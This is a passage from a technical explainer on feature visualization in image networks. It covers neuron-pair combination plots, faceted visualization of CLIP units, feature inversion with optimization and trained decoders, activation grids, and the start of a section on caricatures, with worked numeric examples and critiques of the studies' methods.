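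2. Maximize each neuron separately, and divide its activations by the highest value it reached.
3. Choose 60 target angles θ, one every 6°, each with the target vector (cos θ, sin θ).
4. Optimize an image for each angle with the cosine-weighted dot product and p = 4.
5. Repeat the optimizations with five different noise seeds.

An angle of 0° means exciting only the first neuron, 45° means exciting both equally, and 90° means exciting only the second. Between 180° and 270°, both neurons should be negative. With 60 angles and five seeds, each pair needs 300 optimizations.

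The objective strongly rewards the right balance between the two neurons' activations. At 45°, an image that gives both neurons 0.5 scores four times as high as one that gives the first neuron 1 and the second 0. A plain sum would give the two images the same score.

Hamblin and colleagues show the results in a *feature combination plot*, whose axes are the two neurons' scaled activations. For each angle, a point marks the best result of the five seeds, and some of the optimized images appear next to their points. A gray cloud shows the responses to photographs. A red loop shows the average score at each angle as a proportional distance from the center. Where optimized points lie far out and there are no gray points, the network can represent a combination that the photographs don't contain.

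The clearest conflict was between the most anti-correlated pair of neurons in conv2d2, the last convolutional layer before the Inception modules. These neurons respond to stripes in opposite orientations. Photographs rarely made both neurons positive, and it was also very hard to do so through optimization. The red loop collapsed between 0° and 90°, but not in the other three quarters of the plot.

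That quarter is the only one in which both values pass through the next ReLU. Hamblin and colleagues therefore suggest that the network has learned to prevent the two neurons from being active together because their joint activity would increase the training loss. This is plausible but untested. Another possible explanation is that inhibiting each other's patterns makes each neuron a more precise detector of orientation. Deleting the inhibiting weights and measuring the loss would be a more direct test.

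Other anti-correlated pairs didn't show this conflict, and optimizing them together produced the combinations that were rare in photographs. This is good evidence that correlation and compatibility are different.

Two other pairs had uncorrelated responses to photographs but differed in how active both neurons could be at once. In the first pair, at the limit, a gain in one neuron's activation required about an equal loss in the other's. In the second, both neurons could be strongly active together with little loss. Curves of the form |y₁|^q + |y₂|^q = 1 describe both cases, where y₁ and y₂ are the two activations, scaled so that each neuron's maximum is 1. When the activations are equal, each is 0.5 for q = 1, 0.71 for q = 2, and 0.92 for q = 8. The first pair followed the curve for q = 1, and the second followed a curve with a much larger q.

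A linear trade-off could come from inhibition in the network, but if the target is a channel average, dividing the image between two patterns gives the same result. Hamblin and colleagues call their targets neurons but don't specify whether they used one position or the average over all positions. Repeating the test at one position, with patterns small enough to overlap, would show which explanation is right.

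The examples, from a short paper that Hamblin and colleagues presented as a conference poster, don't show how common each pattern is. Testing every pair of the 192 channels in conv2d2 would take about 5.5 million optimizations, at 300 for each of the 18,336 pairs.

### When the optimizer finds no joint image

Failed optimization doesn't prove that a combination is impossible. Gradient ascent finds local maxima, and five random starts may all lead to poor ones. The techniques that suppress noise also exclude some images, which may include the only ones that achieve the combination. The red loop is also hard to interpret because it averages over seeds. An average of 0.2 could mean that all five runs scored 0.2, or that one scored 1 and the others scored 0. The points for the best seed help distinguish these cases.

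A failure to activate both neurons would be more informative if the optimization started from better images. For the two stripe detectors, one could start from an image that overlays both orientations, or start from the optimal image for one neuron and then try to activate the other. If optimization still failed from many different starts and with a less restrictive set of images, a real conflict between the neurons would be more likely.

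For some pairs, the weights can prove that joint activation is impossible. If two neurons take the same inputs from a layer with a ReLU, adding their values gives

pre₁ + pre₂ = b₁ + b₂ + Σ_k (w₁ₖ + w₂ₖ) · a_k, with every a_k ≥ 0

If b₁ + b₂ and every w₁ₖ + w₂ₖ are zero or negative, the total can't be positive, so every image leaves at least one of the two neurons inactive. The stripe model meets this condition with k = 1.5, because each pair of weights adds up to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, but not with k = 0.5. Real neurons have many inputs and may not meet the condition even if no image activates both, since some combinations of inputs never occur. But checking the condition takes very little computation and, unlike optimization, can prove that no image activates both neurons.

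An optimized image that activates both neurons shows that they can be active at the same time, but photographs may never activate both, and later layers may not respond sensibly to the combination.

### More than two features

Trying every combination of directions becomes impractical as the number of features grows. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) instead use a photograph to choose the combination. They estimate how much each neuron contributes to the predicted class, select the six with the largest contributions, and maximize the sum of their activations. They then use CLIP to find words that match the resulting image. For a photograph of a cat, this gave "whisker spots", while an older method that used the whole photograph gave "cushions".

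To check the images, they measured how often the classifier assigned the optimized image to the same class as the photograph. They tested individual neurons and features from a sparse autoencoder:

| Classifier | Six neurons | Six autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 79% | 48% |
| ViT | 11% | 99% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 8% | 89% |

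The first three are convolutional networks, and the last two are vision transformers. Neurons worked better in every convolutional network, while autoencoder features worked far better in the transformers. Yamauchi and colleagues attribute the transformers' poor results to features spread across many neurons.

Negative activations may be another cause. A neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by an average gradient. An activation of −2 and a gradient of −3 give a contribution of +6, so the method may select this neuron as evidence for the class. But maximizing the neuron raises its activation from −2, which lowers the class score because the gradient is negative. This can't happen if the activations come after a ReLU, as they do at the end of a ResNet, but a transformer's output features can be negative. Multiplying each selected neuron's activation by the sign of its original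 activation before adding them up would test this explanation.

The optimized image can also keep the class without containing all six features. One or two may dominate the sum, as the bell pepper can displace the candle, and still be enough for the classifier to label the image a cat. In a ResNet, the original photograph shows that the six neurons can be active together, since a neuron with zero activation makes no contribution. Comparing each neuron's activation in the photograph and in the optimized image would show whether the optimization preserved the combination or only its strongest part.

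## Choosing which facet of a unit to show

Some units respond to several kinds of image that look nothing alike, and a single optimized image can rarely show them all. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes such a unit in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image network. It responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and drawings of him, and to the written word "spider". By contrast, InceptionV1 has a unit that detects people in photographs but hardly responds to drawings of faces or to text.

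Each distinct kind of image that excites a unit is a *facet*. Units in ordinary classifiers have facets too. For example, a dog-head detector may respond to heads that face left, right or forward. Goh and colleagues report that maximizing a unit with several facets often gives either a nonsensical mixture of them or an image of just one. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of language models, reserves the word "faceted" for units whose facets share a meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons. It calls a unit that responds to dice and poetry polysemantic, but acknowledges that the distinction is subjective. The methods below work the same way for both kinds of unit.

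### Different starting images and diversity terms

One way to reach different facets is to start the optimization in different places. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, did this for the class units of a version of AlexNet:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class through the network, and record the 4,096 activations of the last hidden layer for each.
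2. Place the photographs on a plane so that those with similar activations are close together.
3. Divide them into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the center of each cluster, and start activation maximization from that average.

For "grocery store", the results included rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and the front of a shop. But the objective is the same in every run, so only the starting image keeps the optimization in one facet. The starting image can also affect the result more than the target class does. The network classified two of the "grocery store" images as "custard apple" and "fig", and ranked "grocery store" second. Nguyen and colleagues point out that many training photographs of grocery stores show rows of fruit.

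Another method, from *Feature Visualization*, optimizes several images together and rewards them for being different. For each image, the program computes a Gram matrix G, whose entries measure how strongly two channels are active at the same positions:

G[i, j] = Σ_{x,y} a[x, y, i] · a[x, y, j]

It then subtracts from the objective the cosine similarity between the Gram matrices of every pair of images. A Gram matrix sums over positions and so discards the layout, which means that moving the same texture to another part of the image doesn't count as a difference.

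Generating diverse images corrected a mistaken impression of unit 143 in mixed4a. The ordinary image has eyes and downward curves, which suggests the top of a dog's head. Some of the diverse images have no eyes, and one has upward curves, so the unit seems to respond mostly to fur. Photographs that activate the unit supported this, including one of a spoon with a color and texture similar to fur. However, requiring the images to differ can also add unrelated details, and the researcher can't choose which facets appear. For a unit that responds to balls, the diverse images didn't cleanly separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls.

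### The faceted objective

Goh and colleagues let the researcher name the facet. They split the network at an earlier layer. The function g turns the image x into that layer's activations, and f turns those activations into the value of the unit. The method has three steps:

1. Collect images that share a theme, such as faces, along with generic natural images.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from the activations g(x). Its weights are w.
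3. Maximize f(g(x)) + wᵀ( g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) ), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

The gradient ∇f is taken with respect to the earlier layer's activations, not the pixels. Written out, the objective is

f(g) + Σ_i w_i · g_i · ∂f/∂g_i

The product g_i · ∂f/∂g_i estimates how much activation i contributes to the unit, just as a similar product estimated contributions to class scores in the Activation Atlas. The weight w_i measures how strongly that activation indicates the theme. The second term is therefore large when the activations that indicate a face also excite the unit.

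A linear unit makes the effect easier to see. If f(g) = b + Σ_i v_i g_i, the gradient is v, and the objective becomes

b + Σ_i (1 + w_i) · v_i · g_i

The method reweights the unit's inputs. An input with v_i = 0 still has no effect, however strongly it indicates the theme. If all the classifier's weights were equal, the objective would only rescale the unit's response and wouldn't favour any facet. A stack of convolutions and ReLUs is linear as long as no ReLU switches on or off, so the same formula describes small changes to the activations in a deeper network.

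The classifier's weights are a concept activation vector for the theme, so the facet image may show something that usually appears with faces, such as the blurred background of a portrait, instead of a face.

### Why the gradient matters

A simpler objective would be f(g(x)) + wᵀg(x), which adds a theme detector's output to the unit's activation, so the image can satisfy one term without the other.

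Suppose that the earlier layer has two features, one for Spider-Man's mask (g₁) and one for ordinary faces (g₂). Only the mask excites the unit, so f = g₁. The face classifier gives the mask a weight of 0.5 and ordinary faces a weight of 2. The two objectives are then:

- without the gradient: g₁ + 0.5g₁ + 2g₂ = 1.5g₁ + 2g₂
- with the gradient: g₁ + 0.5g₁ · 1 + 2g₂ · 0 = 1.5g₁

If the image can contain only one feature, at a strength of 1, the simpler objective gives an ordinary face a score of 2 and the mask a score of 1.5, so the optimizer would draw an ordinary face, which leaves the unit at zero. With the gradient, the ordinary face scores 0, so the optimizer would draw the mask instead.

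A third feature, g₃, could be the word "spider", which excites the unit as much as the mask does but has a classifier weight of −0.5. Maximizing the unit alone favours neither the mask nor the word. The faceted objective is 1.5g₁ + 0.5g₃, which favours the mask. A text classifier that weights the two features the opposite way would favour the word.

Goh and colleagues found that the version with the gradient gave far better images. They believe the gradient filters out activations irrelevant to the unit. They also used the product g ⊙ ∇f in place of the plain activations in the diversity term, and describe the improvement as dramatic. But they give no measurements for either comparison. The theme detector in the simpler objective may also have produced much larger numbers than the unit, in which case giving it a smaller weight would have helped. Comparing the two versions at several weights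 would show how much of the improvement comes from the gradient.

### What the facets showed in CLIP

The researchers chose the themes in advance and used the same ones for many units. OpenAI's announcement of the study lists six: text, face, logo, architecture, indoor and nature. The researchers took the training images for faces from two portrait collections, and those for architecture, indoor scenes and nature from SUN397, a collection of labelled scenes. They also had a theme for body pose, based on a set of photographs with boxes drawn around the objects.

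The face theme was especially useful for units that respond to emotions. These units respond to words, body language and drawings as well as faces. The happiness unit, for example, responds to both smiles and the word "joy". With the face theme, their images show expressions such as smiling, crying or wide-eyed shock. Units for geographic regions are just as varied, responding to place names, buildings, clothing, wildlife and the faces of people who live there, so an image of only one of these would be a poor summary.

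Goh and colleagues also examined a sample of 50 units and judged 76% of them interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). Another 18% were polysemantic but had interpretable facets, and they couldn't interpret the remaining 6%. Their overview shows each unit with whichever of the ordinary and faceted images illustrates it best. This makes a good catalogue, but we can't tell from it how often the faceted objective works. They had trouble getting feature visualization to work at all on the largest CLIP models and couldn't identify why.

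Looking at facets separately can also help explain why a unit responds to unrelated things. Unit 55 of mixed4e in InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars. Its visualizations include a complete cat's head with whiskers, as well as the chrome and corners of a car, so Goh and colleagues concluded that it detects two separate things rather than a shared feature, such as the resemblance between cat eyes and headlights. Some CLIP units are harder to classify. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common except their spelling. These concepts may overlap in the text facet, although this could be a coincidence.

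### Facets that the unit hardly responds to

The main risk is that the image shows the requested theme even though the unit hardly responds to it. The gradient removes features that contribute nothing to the unit, but not those that contribute very little.

For example, suppose a word excites a unit with a weight of 1 and a face excites it with a weight of 0.05. If the face classifier gives the word a weight of 0 and the face a weight of 30, the word scores 1 and the face scores 0.05 × (1 + 30) = 1.55. The optimizer therefore produces a face, even though a face activates the unit only 5% as much as the word would. The face scores higher than the word whenever its classifier weight is above 19. The published formula has no separate setting for the strength of the theme, so the strength depends on the scale of w, which depends on how the classifier was trained.

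The objective can reward a feature that inhibits the unit. Suppose a word has a weight of −1 in the unit and −3 in the face classifier. The second term of the objective multiplies these weights to give 3, so the word's total weight is −1 + 3 = 2. Adding the word would raise the score while lowering the unit's activation. Counting only positive contributions to the unit's activation in the second term would prevent this.

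Both problems are easy to detect by recording f(g(x)) alone, without the theme term, for the finished image. If the ordinary image activates the unit to 100 and the face image activates it to 5, the unit doesn't have much of a face facet. If the face image reaches 80, the facet is more credible, but an optimized image can still activate a unit in ways that no photograph does.

Photographs of the theme are therefore a necessary second check, and they should vary within the theme. To test a unit that responds to Donald Trump, Goh and colleagues collected photographs of various people giving speeches at a microphone and measured the unit's response to each person. The response was strongest for Trump and weaker for people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. This shows that the unit distinguishes between people, which comparing faces with landscapes couldn't have shown.

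They also examined a few units across their whole range of activation, with labelers who couldn't see how strongly each image activated the unit. A unit for mental illness responded most strongly to words such as "depression" and more weakly to sad or stressed faces. A unit for East Africa responded most strongly to flags and country names, while its medium activations seemed mostly about people's ethnicity. Faceted images of these units could show a face and a word equally clearly, so a reader couldn't tell that one activates the unit much more than the other. Printing the activation under each image would solve this.

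### Finding the facets automatically

A researcher who chooses the themes in advance will miss any facet that nobody thought of. Much of the later work therefore groups the images that excite a unit and looks for facets in the groups. (The code that OpenAI released with the CLIP study had seen no changes since March 2021 when Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, last checked it in April 2025.)

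*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) clusters a unit's most strongly activating images and finds a direction for each cluster. One unit with two meanings gave two directions, each responding to only one meaning, while another with a single meaning gave one direction. Researchers can then maximize each direction like any other. The paper suggests that concepts may vary continuously in activation space, which it links to facets. If so, the number of facets depends partly on where the researcher draws the boundaries between them.

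Dividing almost any set of images into two groups makes each group more uniform, so clusters alone don't prove that a unit has separate facets. When Dreyer divided the images for each of 2,048 units in ResNet-50 into two groups, the images within a group became more alike for most units. The increase in similarity was larger for only a few hundred units, which are the better candidates for having several meanings.

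Images can also look different but excite a unit for the same reason, so it makes sense to group them by their contributions to the unit. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) does this in language models by multiplying the activations that enter a unit by the unit's weights, entry by entry, and clustering the results. For a linear unit, the weights are the gradient, so this is the same product g ⊙ ∇f as in the faceted objective. *DUNE* (2026) clusters contributions in vision models and computes an average direction for each cluster. A unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans should give three clusters. The average directions could replace the classifier's weights in the faceted objective, so nobody would have to choose themes by hand.

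A cluster also isn't part of the network, so there may be no single activation to maximize. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) raises this objection to methods that only identify which concept is active. If each concept had its own channel, the ordinary channel objective would be enough.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) makes the image's activations resemble those of a set of reference photographs, instead of maximizing an activation. For a hidden unit, the references are the photograph patches that activate it most. The program multiplies each activation in several earlier layers by its relevance to the unit, sorts the results for each channel, and compares them with the sorted values from the references. Without the relevance scores, the image for a unit that detects bird beaks might include grass, because birds often stand on grass.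 The faceted objective weights by contribution for the same reason.

A natural way to select a facet with this method would be to take the references from a single cluster. This would also reduce the risk of inventing a facet, because the references are real photographs that excite the unit. The image can show only what the photographs contain, though, so it is less useful for discovering unexpected responses. Görgün and colleagues report that people found their images easier to understand than those from earlier methods, but an image that is easy to understand may still activate the unit less than an ordinary optimized one.

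*DEXTER* (2025) optimizes the words of a prompt to make Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, generate a picture that excites the chosen units. A researcher could use the fixed part of the prompt to choose a facet by naming a theme. But Stable Diffusion can draw a convincing face whether or not the unit responds to faces, so checking the unit's activation would be even more important here than with the faceted objective.

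## Reconstructing an image from a layer's activations

In *feature inversion*, a program tries to reproduce the activations that a layer has for a given photograph, instead of making activations as large as possible. It targets the whole layer at once, and the reconstructed image helps show which properties of the photograph the layer retains.

### The inversion loss

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, were the first to apply inversion to modern convolutional networks. They extended the work in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2016). Write Φ(x) for the layer's activations for an image x, and x₀ for the photograph. The 2016 version starts from random noise and minimizes

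R(x) + C · ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² / ‖Φ(x₀)‖²

R(x) penalizes extreme pixel values and sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. The fraction measures the mismatch, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the image's activations are all zero. Without the division, a layer with activations ten times as large would have a mismatch 100 times as large, and the penalty would hardly affect the result.

The constant C sets how much a good match counts compared with a smooth image. Mahendran and Vedaldi used 300 for the early layers of AlexNet and 1 for its last three layers. These layers are fully connected, meaning each unit takes input from the entire previous layer.

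To match only part of a layer, they multiply both differences and targets by a mask M, which is 1 for the chosen activations and 0 for the rest:

‖(Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)) ⊙ M‖² / ‖Φ(x₀) ⊙ M‖²

Inversion is closely related to maximizing a direction. With a for the image's activations and a⁰ for the photograph's,

−‖a − a⁰‖² = 2a · a⁰ − ‖a‖² − ‖a⁰‖²

The last term is constant, so inversion maximizes a dot product while limiting the size of the activations. Caricatures maximize the dot product without this limit. If the photograph's activations are (3, 0), an image with activations (3, 4) has the same dot product with them as a perfect match, but its mismatch is 16/9 instead of 0. Inversion therefore penalizes features that the photograph lacks.

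### What a reconstruction shows

All the images that give a layer the same activations form an *equivalence class*. Later layers receive the same input for every image in the class, so they produce the same output. The layer has discarded any property that differs between images in the class and retained any property they all share.

Suppose an image is a row of four pixels with values of zero or more, and the layer computes only their sum and their maximum. The photograph is (0, 0, 1, 0), so its activations are (1, 1). Exactly four images have these activations, each with one pixel at 1 and the others at 0. The activations therefore show that there is one bright pixel and how bright it is, but not where it is.

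The next table adds a smoothness penalty, the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels.

| Image | Activations | Mismatch | Penalty | Total, C = 1 | Total, C = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0), the photograph | (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) | (1, ¼) | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 | 5.6 |

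The photograph never scores best. With C = 20, the best of these images have the bright pixel at one end, entirely because the penalty is lower where the pixel has only one neighbour. With C = 1, the uniform gray row scores best, although it doesn't match the activations.

A detail in one reconstruction may come from the penalty or the starting noise. Running the optimization from several random starts shows which details vary, and repeating it with a different penalty shows which details depend on the penalty.

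### Results for AlexNet and two VGG networks

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of AlexNet for 100 ImageNet photographs outside its training set. They measured error as the distance between the reconstruction's activations and the target activations, divided by the average distance between two photographs' activations. An error of 10% means that the reconstruction's activations are ten times closer to the target than a typical other photograph's are. The table gives the average errors for the convolutional and fully connected layers. The original image has 154,587 numbers.

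| Layer | Numbers in the layer | Weak smoothness penalty | 10 times stronger | 100 times stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 290,400 | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% |
| conv2 | 186,624 | 12.4% | 20.0% | 39.7% |
| conv3 | 64,896 | 14.5% | 14.4% | 25.6% |
| conv4 | 64,896 | 14.9% | 13.3% | 23.3% |
| conv5 | 43,264 | 12.6% | 15.4% | 25.7% |
| fc6 | 4,096 | 12.4% | 14.2% | 18.6% |
| fc7 | 4,096 | 12.8% | 15.4% | 17.1% |
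| fc8 (class logits) | 1,000 | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

Reconstructions from the logits have the lowest error but look least like the photographs. This can happen because the error compares activations, not pixels. An image has to match only 1,000 logits, so many images come close.

Reconstructions from the first few layers are almost exact copies of the photograph. They get fuzzier with depth but remain faithful through all the convolutional layers, which is the basis for the claim that several layers retain "photographically accurate" information. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers are a jumble of parts that resemble those in the photograph, although even fc8 preserves some details of the particular image.

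In the 2016 experiments, Mahendran and Vedaldi also inverted VGG-M, which resembles AlexNet but has more filters, and the much deeper VGG-VD-16, also known as VGG16. VGG-M gave sharper reconstructions than AlexNet. VGG-VD-16 loses detail more gradually, and the nose and eyes of a fox stay clearer in its last convolutional layers than in those of VGG-M.

Differences among four reconstructions of the same image show what the layers of VGG-VD-16 discard. For a photograph of a spoonbill, a wading bird, the reconstructions from conv5_2 differ slightly in leg position. Those from fc7 contain several copies of the bird or its parts, at different places and sizes. For an abstract painting, the texture stays the same across reconstructions, while the edges, corners and colored patches move. ImageNet has no class for such patterns, so the layers can represent more than the object classes the network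 was trained to recognize.

Some changes were systematic. In reconstructions from fc7, a monkey's eye was about 20% larger than in the photograph, and the patches in the painting were about 70% larger. Many reconstructions from deep layers also had large green areas. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute the green areas to the network, because the penalty treats all colors equally.

When a mask limited the match to the central 5 × 5 positions of a layer, the reconstruction showed part of the photograph, sometimes a much smaller part than the receptive fields cover. Masks were also applied to a close variant of AlexNet whose early filters form two separate groups. One group's reconstruction contained mostly color, and the other's contained mostly sharp edges and brightness.

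Because the reconstructions matched the photograph's activations imperfectly, Mahendran and Vedaldi also tested whether the network assigned them to the same class as the photograph. With a suitable C, it did so for more than 80% of the reconstructions in most cases. This is evidence that the classifier treats the jumbled images from deep layers like the original photographs.

The reconstructions that are easiest to understand are the ones the penalty shapes most. Thirteen people compared reconstructions made with no penalty, a weak one and a strong one. For all four layers tested, they found the images easier to understand with at least a weak penalty, and for the deepest, a strong penalty made them much easier. With a very weak penalty, reconstructions from deep layers matched the activations accurately but barely resembled natural images.

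### Decoders that return an average

A second network can learn the inversion. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a separate decoder f for each of several AlexNet layers, using ImageNet photographs and their activations. They minimized the average of ‖x − f(Φ(x))‖², the squared pixel error between a photograph x and the image decoded from its activations Φ(x).

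The decoder that minimizes this error returns the conditional expectation, f(Φ₀) = E[x | Φ(x) = Φ₀], which is the average of all natural images with activations Φ₀, weighted by how common they are. In the four-pixel example, if the bright pixel is equally likely to be anywhere, the decoder returns (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This average isn't in the equivalence class, since its maximum is ¼ instead of 1. If 70% of photographs have the bright pixel in third place and 10% have it in each of the others, the decoder returns (0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1), even though the layer's activations contain no information about position.

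| | Optimization | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| What has to match | Activations | Pixels |
| Result if many images fit | One of them | Their average |
| Source of missing details | Penalty and starting noise | Training photographs |
| Time per image on a GPU | About 6 seconds | About 5 milliseconds |

Blur in a decoder's output is informative because it appears where the images that could have produced the activations differ. Dosovitskiy and Brox found that their decoders' reconstructions lost fine detail with depth and became much worse between conv5 and fc6, but kept color and the rough position of objects even when made from the class scores. The optimized reconstructions they used for comparison lost both color and position in the higher layers.

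The difference probably arises because the two methods minimize different errors. If changing a color alters the logits only slightly, an optimized image can have the wrong color and still match the target logits to within a few percent. A decoder is penalized for wrong colors during training, so it learns to use even weak evidence of color. A layer may therefore still encode a property that varies between optimized reconstructions, unless the reconstructions match its activations very closely.

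Decoders can also add information that the representation doesn't contain. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained decoders on hand-designed descriptions of edges computed from grayscale versions of the photographs. These descriptions contain no color, but the decoders often colored grass, trees and sky correctly because they had learned the usual colors of such things.

A test with an apple helps rule out this kind of guessing for AlexNet. Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to green and blue, and the decoder could recover the color from the logits. Most of this information was in the lower logits, since setting the five highest to zero affected the reconstruction less than keeping only those five.

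They also changed the activations before decoding them. In fc6, replacing every nonzero activation with the same positive value hardly affected the reconstruction, while setting a random half of the activations to zero damaged it more. This means most of the recoverable information in fc6 is in which units are active rather than how strongly they are active.

AlexNet loses image detail mainly because it is trained to classify, not because its layers are too small. Dosovitskiy and Brox tested this by training AlexNet's weights along with the decoder's. They could then recover the image almost perfectly from conv5, even though it had the same number of activations as before.

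Later decoders avoid the blur, but sharper images aren't necessarily more accurate. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) attributes the over-smoothed results to averaging and trains a decoder with other losses. According to *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018), one of these losses rewards images that a second network classifies as real photographs. This encourages the decoder to add plausible texture where the activations don't determine it.

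### A small image for every position

An activation grid treats each position in a layer separately. The technique comes from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, and the notebook Lucid's *Activation Grids* applies it to a photograph of a dog and a cat:

1. Run the photograph through InceptionV1 and collect the activation vector at each of the 196 positions in mixed4d.
2. Use each vector as the target of a direction objective, and optimize a separate image 48 pixels wide.
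3. Trim the edges of the 196 images and arrange them in a 14 × 14 grid.

Grids for successive layers show combinations of edges, then textures and three-dimensional shapes, then ears, snouts, heads and legs. (The Activation Atlas uses the same kind of small image, but for averages over many photographs.)

Unlike an inversion, a grid doesn't need to work as a single image, so running the assembled grid through the network might give quite different activations. The program also sets the layout, so a snout in the right place doesn't show that inversion could recover position from the layer. Receptive fields in mixed4d are large, so the snout that caused the activation may lie partly outside the cell.

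The image that maximizes a dot product also doesn't show how strong the original response was. Multiplying the target vector by ten multiplies the objective by ten but doesn't change the best image, so a weak response can look as vivid as a strong one. The inversion loss would distinguish the two.

If the program optimizes all the images independently, similar vectors can give distracting differences, such as dog snouts that face in different directions. Lucid solves this by using matrix factorization to sort the vectors into six overlapping groups. Before conversion to valid colors, image i is then

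0.7 · uniqueᵢ + 0.5 · Σ_j g_ij · group_j

where g_ij is the strength of group j at position i. Like the shared component in a row of interpolated images, the group terms encourage similar pictures for similar vectors, so the agreement between neighbours is partly a product of the method. To save memory, the program also optimizes a random 64 of the images at each step.

### Current vision encoders

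Most recent inversion work is on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute a vector, called a token, for each patch. *Super-Resolution in The Right Latent Space* (2026) measures the loss of detail across the 24 layers of DINOv3-L, a large model trained without labels. A small decoder reconstructed images from each layer, and a linear classifier predicted their ImageNet class.

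| Layer of DINOv3-L | Reconstruction quality (PSNR) | Typical pixel error, as a share of the full range | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40.95 dB | 0.9% | 6.5% |
| Last | 28.09 dB | 3.9% | 83.6% |

The third column follows from the second, because PSNR is a logarithmic measure of the squared error. The reconstructions lose detail as the class becomes easier to identify from the activations, much as in AlexNet. However, the decoder was overfitted to a few images and could partly memorize them, so the decline from layer to layer is better evidence than the values themselves.

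Two systems for generating images rely on the same pattern. *DINO-Tok* (2025) combines the last layer of a DINO model with an early layer that supplies fine texture, and *DecQ* (2026) recovers lost detail from intermediate layers.

How a model was trained also affects how well images can be reconstructed from its activations. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) compared SigLIP, which is trained only to match images with texts, and SigLIP2, which is also trained to write captions and fill in hidden parts of images. They trained decoders on 115,000 photographs. SigLIP2 gave better reconstructions at all four resolutions they tested, whether they measured similarity with CLIP or with SigLIP2 itself. For a 224-pixel image, each model's last layer has 150,528 numbers, as many as the image itself, so the size of the layer can't explain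 the difference. But SigLIP2 was also trained on multilingual data, so its additional tasks may not be the only cause.

The same study gives good evidence that these models retain color. Allakhverdov and colleagues found a single rotation or reflection of the token vectors that corresponds to swapping red and blue. They fitted it without using the decoder, then applied it to the activations for new photographs. The decoder reconstructed those photographs with red and blue swapped.

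*Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) challenges the assumption that such encoders can't preserve pixel-level detail. Its decoders reached an FID (lower is better) of 0.16 with MAE (a model trained to fill in hidden patches), 0.49 with DINOv2 and 0.53 with SigLIP2. The order again favours training on images themselves. But FID compares sets of images, so invented but realistic texture can score well. Pixel errors for individual photographs would be a better test of what the encoder retained.

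Optimization still works on these models. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added random noise to activations and then inverted them. For lower to middle layers of VGG19, the recovered images had a correlation above 0.9 with the originals, even when the noisy activations had a correlation of only 0.3 with the original activations. The results were similar for lower to middle layers of DINOv2 and lower layers of CLIP.

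This robustness suggests that the layers store information redundantly. If a layer held 100 copies of each pixel, for example, averaging them would reduce independent noise tenfold. Many different activation vectors, including some that no image would produce exactly, lead back to nearly the same image. This differs from an equivalence class, which contains many images with the same activations.

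Some tokens in recent transformers, called registers, don't belong to any patch. *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026) reconstructs 256-pixel images from the four registers of a DINOv2 model. These hold 3,072 numbers, 64 times fewer than the image, but the decoder recovers the overall scene. The examples in the main paper were chosen after looking at the results. The decoder also learned from only 100 ImageNet classes, so it may fill in much of a typical scene from its training rather than from the registers.

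None of these reconstructions shows whether the network uses the information it retains. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) therefore also tests how intervening on features changes the network's predictions. In all 48 settings tested, intervening on the groups of features that most supported a prediction reduced the network's preference for that prediction more than intervening on random groups did. The paper produces its pictures with a direct formula instead of searching for a matching image. Because the formula also takes into account how the network processed the original input, the pictures may contain details that the target activations alone don't determine.

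## Exaggerating what a layer or a unit responds to in a photograph

The best possible inversion matches a photograph's activations exactly. A *caricature* has activations in roughly the same proportions as the photograph's, but larger. If a layer responds to a fox's head, for example, the head should become more prominent in the caricature. *Feature accentuation* also works from a photograph, but it exaggerates only one chosen feature, such as a channel or a class.

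### The caricature objective

A caricature maximizes a · a⁰, summed over every channel and position in the layer, where a is the activations of the image being optimized and a⁰ is the photograph's. a⁰ stays fixed during optimization, but the objective doesn't stop a from growing beyond it.

The next table compares this with inversion for a layer with only two activations, which are (3, 1) for the photograph. The last two columns show each score as a multiple of the photograph's score.

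| Activations a | Inversion mismatch | Dot product | Cosine-weighted, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), the photograph | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (6, 2) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (7, 0) | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.89 |
| (5, 5) | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |

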